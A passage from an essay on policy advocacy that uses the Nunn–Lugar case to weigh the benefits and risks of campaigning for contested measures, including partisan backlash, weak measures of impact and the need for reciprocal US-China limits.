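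The Nunn–Lugar case supports much of this. The first bill already contained the idea but failed for lack of political support, and Lugar's backing helped to pass the second. But the research helped to supply that support, because senators who disliked foreign aid changed their minds after experts explained the danger. Without Carter's report, advocates might have had much less to tell them.

The same argument is weaker for goals when people disagree about whether they would help or harm. Political pressure makes a measure more likely to be adopted, whether it is good or bad. If a campaign doubles the chance of adopting a policy that has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, it doubles the expected harm along with the expected benefit. Campaigning can also tie an idea to one party, and Watney warns that the other party may then oppose it for that reason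 alone. A treaty that needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate would be very unlikely to pass in that case.

Advocates also have trouble showing what they achieved. A group that spends $2 million in Washington can count its meetings and the bills it helped to edit, but there is no agreed standard for how many would justify the spending. An American campaign can also press only one of the two governments that a deal requires. It has probably helped if it persuades Washington to offer China equal limits that both can verify, but if Washington slows down alone, the result depends on what Beijing does next.
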